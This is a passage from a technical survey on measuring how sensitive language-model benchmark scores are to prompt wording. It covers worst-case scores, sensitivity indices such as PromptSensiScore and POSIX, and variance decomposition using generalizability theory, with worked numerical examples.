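The problem at the extremes matters for safety because the worst wordings are there. PromptEval gives each template one value of $\theta$, which raises or lowers the chance of success on every item together, but Sadrieh found that a template is rarely the best or worst for every item. If a template fails because of a quirk that its features don't capture, its estimate may also be close to those of harmless templates with similar features. Maia Polo and colleagues prove that the estimated quantiles approach the true ones as the grid grows, but the proof assumes that the formula for $p_{ij}$ is correct. A cautious tester could use PromptEval to find the templates that look weakest and then run those on all the items.

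The researchers suggest reading the median score as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile as what someone with no experience of writing prompts might get. The last interpretation holds only if the pool contains prompts like the ones inexperienced people write.

Maia Polo and colleagues also ran 100 templates on MMLU with 15 open models from families such as Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma. Scores averaged over the exam's 57 subjects varied little across templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with all 100. Within a single subject, the gap between the best and worst template was around 10 points for most models. A template that helps in one subject often hurts in another, so much of the variation cancels out in the average.

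*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) used the same data to give each model a range of plausible ranks instead of a single rank. In high school macroeconomics, the models fell into clear groups. In abstract algebra, nearly all the ranges overlapped, so the observed order is almost uninformative. The ranges include only the uncertainty that comes from the questions, not the effect of wording, because Neuhof and Benjamini averaged each question's results over the 100 templates before comparing the models.

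### ReliableEval: how many variants to try

PromptEval needs a fixed list of templates. If a tester combines paraphrased instructions, answer orders, labels and separators, the list becomes too long to write out, and the question is how many combinations to draw from it. Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, answer this for the mean and the variance, which statisticians call the first two moments of a distribution. Let $\mathcal S$ be the set of all meaning-preserving changes to a benchmark's prompts and $f(s)$ the model's score with change $s$. Then

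$$\mu_1=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal S}f(s),\qquad \mu_2=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal S}\big(f(s)-\mu_1\big)^2.$$

Both formulas treat every change as equally likely. An evaluation with $n$ randomly drawn changes, or resamplings, counts as reliable if each estimated moment $\hat\mu_k$ is probably close to the true one:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat\mu_k-\mu_k|>\varepsilon\big)<\delta.$$

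Lior and colleagues suggest $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.1$, so the estimated mean should be off by more than one point at most one time in ten. The tester sets these values, decides which changes to include, and then runs a reference model, preferably a cheap one, with $N=100$ resamplings and treats the result as the truth. The tester then takes many subsets of 1, 2, 3 or more resamplings and records how far each subset's moments are from the full set's. The required number, $n^*$, is the smallest subset size for which the 95th percentile of these errors is at most $\varepsilon$. The tester runs every model with $n^*$ resamplings and publishes a box plot of the scores, with the median and the middle half marked.

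This recipe can recommend too few resamplings. Suppose the reference model's scores have a standard deviation of 6 points. The usual formula, $(1.96\times6/1)^2$, requires about 139 resamplings to keep the error in the mean below one point 95% of the time. The recipe would stop at about 59, because it draws its subsets from the same 100 resamplings that it uses as the ground truth, so the error must fall to zero once a subset includes all 100. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the recipe gives 26 instead of 35.

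The limit on the error in the variance is also very loose. When scores run from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.1 is a variance of 0.01, so an estimate of zero variance would still be within the limit. In practice the recipe controls the error in the mean, and someone interested in the worst wordings will need more resamplings than it recommends.

Lior and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-3 and Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU, GPQA-Diamond (198 hard science questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). All five models' scores varied between resamplings, and the boxes in their box plots often overlapped, so a well-chosen prompt could have made a different model look best. The number of resamplings needed depended on both the model and the benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B needed at least as many as the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, which suggests that a small model can be used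 to choose the number for a larger one. Testing cost $420 for Llama-3.3-70B, the reference model, and $60 to $100 for each of the other four.

Some of the measured variation came from sources other than prompt wording. Each SimpleQA resampling also drew a new set of 1,000 questions from about 4,000, which alone produces a standard deviation of about 1.3 points for a model that answers 40% correctly. GPT-4o ran at temperature 1, so its results also include run-to-run variation.

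Newer models can be much steadier on some tests. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared prompts on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. The frontier models scored 97% to 99% with no extra prompt, with an expert persona and with a constrained format, and for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 the scores were equivalent to within 2 points. But three prompts are too few to reveal a rare bad one, and other benchmarks leave more room for variation. When Romanou and colleagues padded prompts with stray characters such as spaces and quotation marks, Claude Opus 4.5's best and worst results differed by 3.3 points, averaged over six benchmarks. The worst padding lowered the score by 1.9 points and the best raised it by about 1.4, so the clean prompt's score was inside the distribution, not at the top.

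Individual answers can change even when the mean score barely does. Faghih and colleagues found that paraphrasing lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA by only 0.9 points, but the mismatch rate was 13.9%.

### Why the worst score keeps falling

Anyone worried about bad wordings may want to report the lowest score across wordings. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) recommend this as a measure of a model's lower bound in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each of a set of open-ended user requests, then checked and corrected the paraphrases by hand. GPT-4 Turbo compared each of the tested model's answers with its own answer and estimated the probability that the tested model's was better. A score of 50 means the two are equally good.

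Llama-2-70B-chat scored 32.23 on the original requests and averaged 29.18 over all eleven wordings. Its score was 9.38 with the worst wording of every request and 54.86 with the best. The other six models had similar gaps. Larger models did not vary less, as the standard deviation was 13.3 for Llama-2-7B-chat and 15.6 for the 70B version.

Cao and colleagues also calculated what they would have found with fewer wordings, by averaging over every possible choice from the eleven:

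| Wordings per request | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average worst score | 29.18 | 21.01 | 17.48 | 13.95 | 11.19 | 9.38 |
| Average best score | 29.18 | 37.34 | 41.97 | 47.55 | 52.18 | 54.86 |

The model and the requests are the same in every column, so the worst score drops by two thirds only because the researchers tested more wordings. They judged ten paraphrases to be enough, on the grounds that the numbers level off. But the eleventh wording still lowered the worst score by 0.55 points, nearly as much as the tenth (0.60), so the worst score could fall below 9.38 if more wordings were tested.

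The lowest of $n$ random draws from a continuous distribution lies, on average, at the quantile $1/(n+1)$. That is the median for one draw, roughly the 8th percentile for eleven and the 1st for 99. A tester who tries more prompts will therefore report a lower minimum, on average, and make the same model look worse. The 5th percentile of scores across a population of prompts does not depend on how many prompts a tester tries, and extra prompts only make the estimate more precise.

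Even a fixed percentile can be hard to estimate from a few wordings. Under the definition in PromptEval, the estimated 5th percentile of 20 or fewer scores is the lowest score. With eleven random wordings, there is a 57% chance ($0.95^{11}$) that none is in the worst 5%. Materials engineers handle this problem with a tolerance bound, a value that a stated share of the population exceeds with a stated confidence.

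Cao and colleagues' worst score is also lower than any single user is likely to experience, because they picked the worst wording separately for each request and then averaged the results. Suppose a test has two items and two templates, and the model gets a different item right with each template. The score is 50% with either template, but the average of the worst results is 0%. Choosing the lowest result also selects for bad luck in the model's sampling or the judge's marking, so part of the drop may have nothing to do with wording.

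Such a user would get little help from the model itself. When Cao and colleagues showed Llama-2-70B-chat the best and worst wordings of a request and asked which would lead to the better answer, it chose correctly 59% of the time, and the smaller Llama models and ChatGPT did no better than guessing. Averaging the model's next-token probabilities over all eleven wordings worked better. Every wording then led to the same answer, and the score was 31.36. This removed both the bad cases and the very good ones, and required several times more computation.

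### One set of scores, five summaries

Suppose a tester runs two models with the same 40 templates and gets these scores:

| | Scores (number of templates) |
|---|---|
| Model A | 36% (1), 76% (9), 80% (20), 84% (10) |
| Model B | 69% (11), 79% (18), 89% (11) |

Model A's mean is (36 + 9 × 76 + 20 × 80 + 10 × 84) / 40 = 79%. Its scores differ from the mean by 43, 3, 1 and 5 points, so the standard deviation is

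$$\sqrt{\frac{1\times43^2+9\times3^2+20\times1^2+10\times5^2}{40}}=\sqrt{55}\approx7.4.$$

Since 5% of 40 is 2, the 5th percentile is the second-lowest score, 76%. The same steps for Model B give the other column:

| Summary | Model A | Model B | A decision it could inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 79% | 79% | Which model to choose if all the templates are equally likely in use |
| Standard deviation | 7.4 points | 7.4 points | How many templates to test for a precise mean |
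| 5th percentile | 76% | 69% | Whether the model reaches a required score with nearly all wordings |
| Minimum | 36% | 69% | Whether to investigate a particular wording before release |
| Maximum | 84% | 89% | Which model and template to use in a product with a fixed prompt |

The two models have the same mean and standard deviation, so a report that gave only these would make them look interchangeable. Someone who assumed a bell curve would estimate the 5th percentile at about 67% for both, which is too low for either. If a model must score at least 75% with at least 95% of templates, Model A passes and Model B fails. If a score below 60% with any wording would be dangerous, Model A has already failed, while Model B has not failed with any template tested so far.

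Model A's bad result depends on one template. Without it, the standard deviation would fall from 7.4 to 2.8 points, but the 5th percentile would stay at 76%. A tester who picked ten of the 40 templates at random would miss that template three times out of four and report a minimum of at least 76%. A low minimum is therefore good evidence that a problem exists, but a high minimum is hard to interpret unless the tester also states how many templates they tried and how they chose them. The same is true of a low maximum in a test of dangerous abilities.

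## Single-number indices of prompt sensitivity

Two imaginary models illustrate how many changed answers a steady total score can hide. On a test of 1,000 items, Model A gets the same 800 right with every variant. Model B gets each item right with probability 0.8, independently for each variant. Both average 80%, and the standard deviation of Model B's total score is only

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{1000}}\approx0.013,$$

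or 1.3 points. Over ten variants, the gap between its best and worst totals would typically be about 4 points. That is less than the median of 7.5 that Sclar and colleagues found with ten formats in 2023, so a spread of total scores would make Model B look steady. But someone who asks Model B the same question in two wordings has a 32% chance (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) of getting one right answer and one wrong one. With Model A the chance is zero.

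Researchers have proposed several indices that compare answers item by item and condense the result into one number. They differ in what they count as a change and what the tester needs to know about the model.

### PromptSensiScore

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, built an index from exactly this comparison of pairs. Let $P$ be the set of variants of one item, and let $Y(p)$ be 1 if the model answers variant $p$ correctly and 0 if not. For open-ended tasks, $Y(p)$ is a mark between 0 and 1 from an LLM judge. The item's score $S$ is the average difference over all pairs of variants, and PromptSensiScore (PSS) is the average of $S$ over the $N$ items:

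$$S=\frac{\sum_{i<j}|Y(p_i)-Y(p_j)|}{\binom{|P|}{2}},\qquad \text{PSS}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}S_n.$$

If a model gets an item right with 9 of 12 variants, 9 × 3 = 27 of the 66 pairs differ, and $S$ is 0.41. If it gets the item right with 11 variants, 11 pairs differ, and $S$ is 0.17. Model A's PSS is 0 and Model B's is about 0.32. Because PSS is an average over pairs, trying more variants makes it more precise without raising or lowering it on average, which is an advantage over the worst score.

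Zhuo and colleagues generally consider a model highly robust if its PSS is below 0.1, though they note that some tasks need more stability than others. A model that is nearly always right passes this threshold easily. If a model's accuracy over all items and variants is $a$, its PSS can't be much above $2a(1-a)$. At 96% accuracy that ceiling is about 0.08, so the model would count as robust even if its errors moved to different items with every wording. On three of the easier benchmarks, Zhuo and colleagues found that PSS fell roughly in a straight line as average accuracy rose, which is partly a consequence of the formula.

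The index is more informative for models that make a fair number of mistakes. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-4o averaged 79.8% over 12 prompts with a PSS of 0.15, about halfway between Model A and Model B. Llama-3-70B averaged 70.8% with a PSS of 0.07. Llama tended to fail its difficult problems with every prompt, while GPT-4o often solved them with some prompts and not with others. Zhuo and colleagues describe this as a choice between "unstable geniuses" and "stable mediocrities". GPT-4o still solved more problems on average, so its higher PSS alone is no reason to prefer Llama.

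PSS is harder to interpret when a judge marks the answers. Five models had a PSS between 0.013 and 0.036 on one benchmark of user requests, AlpacaEval, and between 0.249 and 0.266 on another, Arena Hard. The judge compared the answers with those of a different reference model on each benchmark, and Zhuo and colleagues warn against comparing the two benchmarks' figures directly. For comparison within each benchmark, they give the average difference in marks between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B, which was 0.167 on AlpacaEval and 0.275 on Arena Hard. On Arena Hard, rewording a request changed the mark almost as much as switching to a model nearly nine times the size.

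### Sensitivity and consistency

PSS requires an answer key or a judge. For classification tasks, Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, define an index that requires neither. They have a language model reword the instructions, run every item with each of 30 wordings, and let $p(y\mid x)$ be the average probability that the tested model puts item $x$ in class $y$. With $C$ classes, the item's sensitivity is the normalised entropy

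$$S(x)=-\frac{1}{\ln C}\sum_{y}p(y\mid x)\ln p(y\mid x).$$

The sensitivity index is 0 if every wording leads to the same class and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over all the classes. At temperature 0, a tester can estimate $p(y\mid x)$ by counting answers across wordings, so the method also works with models that return only text. Errica and colleagues used it on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two open models.

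The researchers used the sensitivity index to find a fault in a prompt. The task was to sort questions into six types, and the ten questions with the highest sensitivity for Llama-3-70B were all about dates. "When did the Hindenberg crash?" had a sensitivity of 0.67, and only 17 of the 30 wordings led to the correct class, Number. After the researchers added a sentence to the prompt explaining that dates count as numbers, 29 wordings led to the correct class and the sensitivity fell to 0.08.

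Errica and colleagues' second measure, consistency, does require the correct classes. It compares two items $x$ and $x'$ that belong to the same class:

$$C(x,x')=1-\frac12\sum_{y}\big|p(y\mid x)-p(y\mid x')\big|.$$

Suppose a model labels one Number question as Number under 80% of wordings and as Entity under 20%, while its labels for another Number question are split evenly between the two. The consistency of the pair is 1 − ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.7. If sensitivity and consistency are both high, the wordings cause similar mistakes on all items in a class, and a better prompt may fix them together. If consistency is low, the same wordings cause different mistakes on different items, and the problem may lie in the model.

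Neither sensitivity nor consistency measures accuracy. Errica and colleagues note that a classifier that always gives the same class has a sensitivity near 0 and a consistency near 1, the values they recommend aiming for. Dividing by $\ln C$ also makes sensitivity hard to compare across tasks with different numbers of classes. An item whose answers split 80 to 20 between two classes has a sensitivity of 0.72 if those are the only classes, but 0.19 if there are 14, although the split is the same.

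### POSIX

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) points out that the flip rate, the share of items whose answer changes, misses shifts in probability that leave the answer unchanged. For example, if the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the model's most likely answer is still "yes".

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, measure them directly. Let $x_1,\dots,x_N$ be variants of one prompt and $y_j$ the model's response to $x_j$, with a length of $L_j$ tokens. The index for this set of variants is

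$$\psi=\underset{i\neq j}{\text{average}}\ \frac{\big|\ln P(y_j\mid x_i)-\ln P(y_j\mid x_j)\big|}{L_j},$$

where the average covers all ordered pairs of different variants. POSIX is the average of $\psi$ over all the prompts in a dataset. In words, the tester takes the response to one variant, calculates how likely the model would have been to write the same text after another variant, and records how much the probability changes per token. Suppose a model answers the train problem with "2 hours 35 minutes", which comes to six tokens. If this text has a probability of 0.60 after its own prompt and 0.15 after another, the pair contributes $|\ln(0.15/0.60)|/6\approx0.23$.

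POSIX is calculated without reference to the correct answer. It is low for a model that repeats one wrong answer and high for a model that gives a new wrong answer to every variant, whereas PSS would be 0 for both. But POSIX can also rise for harmless reasons because, as Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge, two responses with the same meaning can have very different probabilities. For example, a prompt that makes "2 h 35 min" more likely than "2 hours 35 minutes" adds to the index, although neither answer would mislead a reader.

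*POSIX: A Prompt Sensitivity Index For Large Language Models* tested eight open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 20 prompt variants of each type (spelling errors, changed templates and paraphrases). For Llama-2-7B on MMLU, POSIX was 0.083 with spelling errors and 1.12 with changed templates, which means the probability per token changed by factors of about 1.09 and 3.1. Templates mattered most on multiple-choice questions, and paraphrases usually mattered most on open-ended requests. Adding one worked example to the prompt nearly always lowered the index, but by very different amounts. For template changes, the index fell from 1.22 to 0.20 for Mistral-7B but only from 1.46 to 1.39 for its instruction-tuned version.

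The calculation takes a lot of computing, because the tester has to find the probability of every response given every version of the prompt. An original prompt and 20 variants require 441 probabilities per item, or 441,000 for a test with 1,000 items. The tester also needs probabilities for text that the model did not write for that prompt, which a service that returns only answers doesn't provide.

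### An index based on interactions between words

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, look for changes in how a model combines the words of a question. Their example is the phrase "green hand", which can mean a beginner, although neither word means that alone. They measure such joint effects by masking words. Let $v$ be the log-odds of the correct answer, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The interaction between words $a$ and $b$ is

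$$I_{ab}=v(ab)-v(a)-v(b)+v(\varnothing),$$

where $v(a)$ is the value when the model sees only $a$, and $v(\varnothing)$ the value when it sees neither. If these are 1.5 for both words, 0.2 and 0.1 for each alone and 0 for neither, the interaction is 1.2. Larger groups of words have a similar formula with alternating plus and minus signs.

To get the index, the researchers change small details of the template, such as capitals and separators, and calculate the interactions again. They rescale the interactions, keep those that are large under at least one of the two templates, and average the relative change:

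$$\text{IPS}=\text{average of}\ \frac{|I-I'|}{\tfrac12\big(|I|+|I'|\big)},$$

where $I$ and $I'$ are the same interaction under the two templates. The average covers the interactions, the pairs of templates and the items. An interaction that stays the same contributes 0. One that changes sign contributes 2, the maximum, whether it was large or small.

For the 50 open models Qin and colleagues tested, the index ranged from 1.268 (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) to 1.752 (Mistral-7B-v0.3). Even the lowest value is high, equal to what the index would be if every interaction shrank to less than a quarter of its size. In the examples the researchers plotted, 60% to 80% of the large interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

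What this internal instability means for someone using the model is less clear. Models with a higher index did give the same answer less often across templates, which supports using the index to compare models. But that correlation doesn't establish that a model with unstable interactions and a stable answer is about to make a mistake. The method also requires a lot of computation. A multiple-choice question with nine words and four one-word options has $2^{13}=8{,}192$ masked versions, and the tester needs the probability of the correct answer for each under every template. Qin and colleagues reduce the number of versions by merging related words or leaving uninformative ones unmasked.

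They found lower sensitivity in larger models, in models trained to follow instructions, in models that use all their parameters for every token, and in prompts with worked examples. Chatterjee and colleagues also found that worked examples reduced sensitivity, but neither model size nor instruction training reliably lowered POSIX. On open-ended requests, the instruction-trained models often had higher POSIX values. The two studies used different models and mostly different prompt changes, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the indices. The finding that larger models are less sensitive applies to a particular index and kind of prompt change and is not a general rule.

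### The gradient bound

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, try to derive the sensitivity from the mathematics of the network. Inside a model, each layer represents the prompt as a long list of numbers, $h$. Let $f(h)$ be the log-probability of a given next token, and let $h_0$ and $h_1$ represent two prompts with the same meaning. If the representations are close together, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

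$$f(h_1)-f(h_0)\approx\nabla f(h_0)\cdot(h_1-h_0).$$

The gradient $\nabla f(h_0)$ describes how fast the log-probability changes as $h$ moves away from $h_0$ in each direction. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so

$$|f(h_1)-f(h_0)|\lesssim\|\nabla f(h_0)\|\,\|h_1-h_0\|.$$

A model should therefore be insensitive to a rewording if its gradient is small or if it represents the two prompts almost identically. Liu and Chu calculated both quantities for 11 models with at most 4 billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to offset this growth. Typing errors usually moved the representation furthest, followed by changes in spacing or punctuation, then by replacing up to three words with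 synonyms. Within each family, models with a higher average bound also had a higher PSS.

The inequality always holds for the linear approximation but can fail for the model, because the expansion omits a remainder that is negligible only when $h_1$ is very close to $h_0$. Suppose $h$ were a single number and the log-probability were $f(h)=-h^2$. At $h_0=0$, the token has a probability of 1 and the gradient is 0, so the formula predicts no change, however far $h_1$ is from $h_0$. At $h_1=2$, the log-probability is −4, which is a probability of about 2%. A guarantee would need the largest gradient anywhere on the line between $h_0$ and $h_1$, but Liu and Chu calculate the gradient only at $h_0$. A full paraphrase can change every word, so there is no reason to expect $h_1$ to be close enough to $h_0$ for the approximation to be accurate. Liu and Chu describe the expansion as local and list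 the missing higher-order terms as a limitation.

A high bound doesn't prove that a model is sensitive either. It permits a large change in probability, but the actual change will be small if the representation moves in a direction that hardly affects the token. Liu and Chu tested the role of distance by replacing the representation of one prompt with that of its variant at a chosen layer. In Qwen1.5-4B, doing this a quarter of the way through the network reduced the average difference in log-probability from 2.49 to 1.66, and doing it three quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73. This fits their explanation, but under almost any theory, copying part of one computation into another should make the results more alike.

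### Separating wording from run-to-run variation

Run-to-run variation can inflate all these indices if the tester samples only one answer per variant, and it can be large even in recent models. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026) repeatedly gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 1,000 customer comments and the same question, such as what the main complaints were. They measured the difference between two lists of themes as the number of themes found in only one list, divided by the combined length of both lists. The average was 0.765, which for two lists of five themes means only about one theme in common.

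The simplest correction is to divide the variation across prompt wordings by the variation across reruns. *ReJump* (2025) does this using the standard deviations across three prompt variants and across three reruns, and treats a ratio near 1 as a sign of robustness. Three of each is far too few, because even if wording had no effect and the results were normally distributed, the ratio would fall between about 0.16 and 6.2 in 95% of such experiments.

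Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, replace the ratio with a permutation test, which needs only the model's text:

1. Sample $k$ answers to the original prompt and $k$ answers to the changed prompt.
2. Convert each answer to an embedding. Calculate the similarity of every pair of answers to the original prompt, and of every pair made up of one answer to each prompt.
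3. Measure how far apart these two sets of similarities are. The researchers use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The result, $T$, is the effect size.
4. Shuffle all $2k$ answers, divide them at random into two groups of $k$, and calculate $T$ again. Repeat this $B$ times.

If the change of prompt has no effect, the real grouping is no different from a random one. The p-value is

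$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffles with a }T\text{ at least as large as the real one}}{1+B}.$$

With 999 shuffles, of which nine reach the real value, it is 10/1000, or 0.01.

Rauba and colleagues measured how instructions such as "Act as a doctor" changed models' answers to a medical question. For GPT-4, the doctor instruction had an effect size of 0.22, which was not significant, while "comedian" had an effect size of 0.32 with a p-value below 0.001. For Gemma-2-9B, a much smaller model, the doctor instruction had a significant effect, with a size of 0.41. These effect sizes are not percentages of answers changed. Two small samples always differ somewhat, so the effect size is above zero even when an instruction has no effect, and the p-value is needed to interpret it.

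A non-significant result means only that the test detected no change in meaning. The sample may have been too small, or the embedding may have missed the difference that matters. For example, "2 hours 35 minutes" and "2 hours 53 minutes" could have very similar embeddings, though only one answer is right. A tester who tries 20 wordings should also expect about one false alarm at the usual 5% threshold. Rauba and colleagues suggest dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.25% and requires at least 399 shuffles. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) describes a similar method that replaces one word at a time to find which words are responsible for an effect.

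A model can answer consistently when the same prompt is rerun and still answer differently when the prompt is reworded. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), language models chose genes from experimental data, and they chose much the same ones each time they received the same prompt. But for one pair of similar prompts, the overlap between the chosen sets was 1.00 for Claude, 0.85 for ChatGPT and 0.15 for Gemini. Some of the prompt variants shifted the emphasis, for example from effect size to statistical significance, so not all of the differences are errors.

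Tests for bias also need to compare the effect of changing a detail such as gender with the effect of an ordinary paraphrase, because either can change a model's answer. When Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, and the difference was not significant. They also re-examined an earlier study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on medical advice. After they allowed for ordinary sensitivity to paraphrase, only 5 of 120 tests were significant.

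### What the indices can be used for

| Index | What the tester needs | Where comparisons make sense |
|---|---|---|
| PromptSensiScore | An answer key or judge; text output is enough | Models with similar accuracy on the same items and variants |
| Sensitivity (Errica and colleagues) | Text output is enough | Models on the same classification task |
| Consistency (Errica and colleagues) | Text output and the correct classes | Models on the same classification task |
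| POSIX | Probabilities of whole responses | Models that split text into tokens the same way, on the same prompts |
| Interaction-based index | Probability of the correct answer on masked prompts | Open models on the same questions and templates |
| Permutation test | Repeated text outputs and an embedding model | Prompt changes tested with the same number of samples and the same embedding |
| Gradient bound | Full access to the network | Models in the same family |

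Chatterjee and colleagues divide by response length so that POSIX can be compared across models and tasks. This only partly works, because models split text into tokens differently. If the total log-probability of an answer changes by 2, the change per token is 0.5 for a model that splits the answer into four tokens and 0.4 for a model that splits it into five. No index in the table can be compared across different sets of prompt variants, as the gap between spelling errors and templates for Llama-2-7B shows.

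None of these indices is a failure rate. If Model C gives the same wrong answer to every variant of every item, its PSS and sensitivity are 0, and its POSIX can be as low as that of a perfect model. Bagal and colleagues say of their own measure that "a system can repeat the same wrong answer."

The problem also arises in less extreme cases. If a model answers each item correctly with probability $p$, its expected PSS is $2p(1-p)$, which is the same for $p$ and $1-p$. A safeguard that blocks a dangerous request in 99% of wordings and one that blocks it in 1% would both get a PSS of about 0.02, well within the range that Zhuo and colleagues call highly robust.

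A high PSS implies some failures, because two answers can differ in correctness only if one of them is wrong. GPT-4o's PSS of 0.15 on HumanEval means that at least about 7% of its answers across the 12 prompts were wrong, and the actual figure was 20%. Model C would have a PSS of 0 even though all its answers were wrong. A safety claim requires an upper bound on the failure rate, and PSS can provide only a lower bound.

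## How much of the variation in scores comes from wording

The indices in the previous section count changed answers. They don't measure how far a published benchmark score might be off because of the wording the tester chose. To estimate that, a tester can split the variance of the answers by source and calculate how much each source adds to the error in the average. This calculation also helps explain why one 2026 study attributes about half of the variance to prompt changes and another attributes 2.7% to them.

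### Four parts of the variance

Let $Y_{ivr}$ be 1 if the model gets item $i$ right with wording $v$ on run $r$, and 0 if not. Let $p_{iv}$ be the chance of a right answer for that item and wording over many runs. Its average over wordings is $p_i$, its average over items is $p_v$, and its average over both is the overall accuracy $p$. Then

$$p_{iv}=p+(p_i-p)+(p_v-p)+(p_{iv}-p_i-p_v+p).$$

The first bracket is the effect of the item, which reflects how hard it is compared with the others. The second is the average effect of the wording across all items. The third is the item-by-wording interaction, which is large when a wording helps on some items and hurts on others. Each bracket averages to zero, and the cross-products cancel, so the variances of the three brackets add up to the variance of $p_{iv}$.

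An actual answer is either right or wrong, which adds variance of $p_{iv}(1-p_{iv})$ from run to run. The total is therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\sigma^2_{\text{item}}+\sigma^2_{\text{word}}+\sigma^2_{\text{item×word}}+\sigma^2_{\text{run}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ is the average of $p_{iv}(1-p_{iv})$. Because $Y$ is always 0 or 1, the four variance components have to add up to $p(1-p)$.

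A test with two items and two wordings is small enough to check by hand:

| Chance of a right answer | Wording A | Wording B | Item average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Item 2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Wording average | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Each item's average differs from the overall average by 0.3, so items contribute 0.3² = 0.09 to the variance. Each wording's average differs from it by 0.2, so wording contributes 0.2² = 0.04. The interaction is 0.1 or −0.1 in every cell, so it contributes 0.01. Variation between runs contributes 0.10, the average of the four within-cell variances (0, 0.16, 0.24 and 0). These contributions add up to the total variance, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

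If a tester draws $N$ items and $V$ wordings at random, and runs every combination $R$ times, the variance of the average score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y)=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{word}}}{V}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item×word}}}{NV}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{NVR}.$$

The wording part of the variance is not divided by the number of items, so adding items does not reduce it. A tester who uses one template has sampled only one wording, however long the benchmark is.

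### Why more items do not help

Take a model with an accuracy of 85%, tested on 1,000 items with a single wording. If a right answer counts as 100 points and a wrong one as 0, single answers have a variance of 85 × 15 = 1,275, and the usual standard error is $\sqrt{1275/1000}$, or 1.1 points. Now let the wording effect have a standard deviation of 2 points, and so a variance of 4. That is only 0.3% of 1,275, but the formula divides the other 1,271 by 1,000 and the 4 by 1:

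$$\sqrt{\frac{1271}{1000}+\frac{4}{1}}\approx2.3,\qquad \sqrt{\frac{1271}{1000}+\frac{4}{10}}\approx1.3.$$

The true standard error with one wording is 2.3 points, about twice the published figure. Using ten wordings reduces it to 1.3 points, while using ten times as many items with the original wording would reduce it only to 2.0.

Adding items can make the published result more misleading. A nominal 95% interval from the usual formula contains the true average about 66% of the time with 1,000 items but only about 27% of the time with 10,000, because the interval gets much narrower while the error from wording stays the same. In Messing's simulations, too, intervals that ignored the choice of prompt and judge did worse as the number of items grew.

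A tester can use ten wordings without collecting more answers. Dividing the 1,000 items among the wordings, 100 each, gives a standard error of 1.3 points from 1,000 answers. Running every item with all ten wordings takes 10,000 answers, but it lowers the error somewhat further and lets the tester estimate the separate parts of the variation.

For a company that uses one fixed template, variation in wording does not contribute to the error, because there are no other wordings to generalise to.

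### Generalizability theory

The method comes from psychometrics, the science of mental testing. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972 as generalizability theory. A pupil's mark depends on which questions are on the test and who marks it, but the examiner wants to know how the pupil would do across all the questions and markers the school might have used. The theory calls that set the universe, and each source of variation, such as questions or markers, a facet. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, applies the theory to benchmarks, with the language model in place of the pupil.

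A generalizability study, or G-study, first estimates the variance components from a trial run. A decision study, or D-study, then puts them into a formula like the one above to compare designs before the full test. If judges cause most of the error, for example, the D-study will show that adding judges reduces error more than adding items does.

For ranking models, the usual summary is the generalizability coefficient. With wordings as a facet, it is

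$$G=\frac{\sigma^2_{m}}{\sigma^2_{m}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{m\times\text{item}}}{N}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{m\times\text{word}}}{V}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{NV}},$$

where $\sigma^2_m$ is the variance between models and $\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}$ is the three-way interaction plus run-to-run variation. A value of 1 means that the differences in scores are all real differences between models. The formula has no term for the overall wording effect, because a wording that costs every model 3 points leaves the ranking alone. Stanford AIMS Lab makes the same point about a lenient judge, who distorts the level of the scores but not their order. A safety claim usually concerns the level. If a developer has to show that a model solves fewer than 10% of a set of hacking tasks, a wording that adds 3 points for every model matters a great deal.

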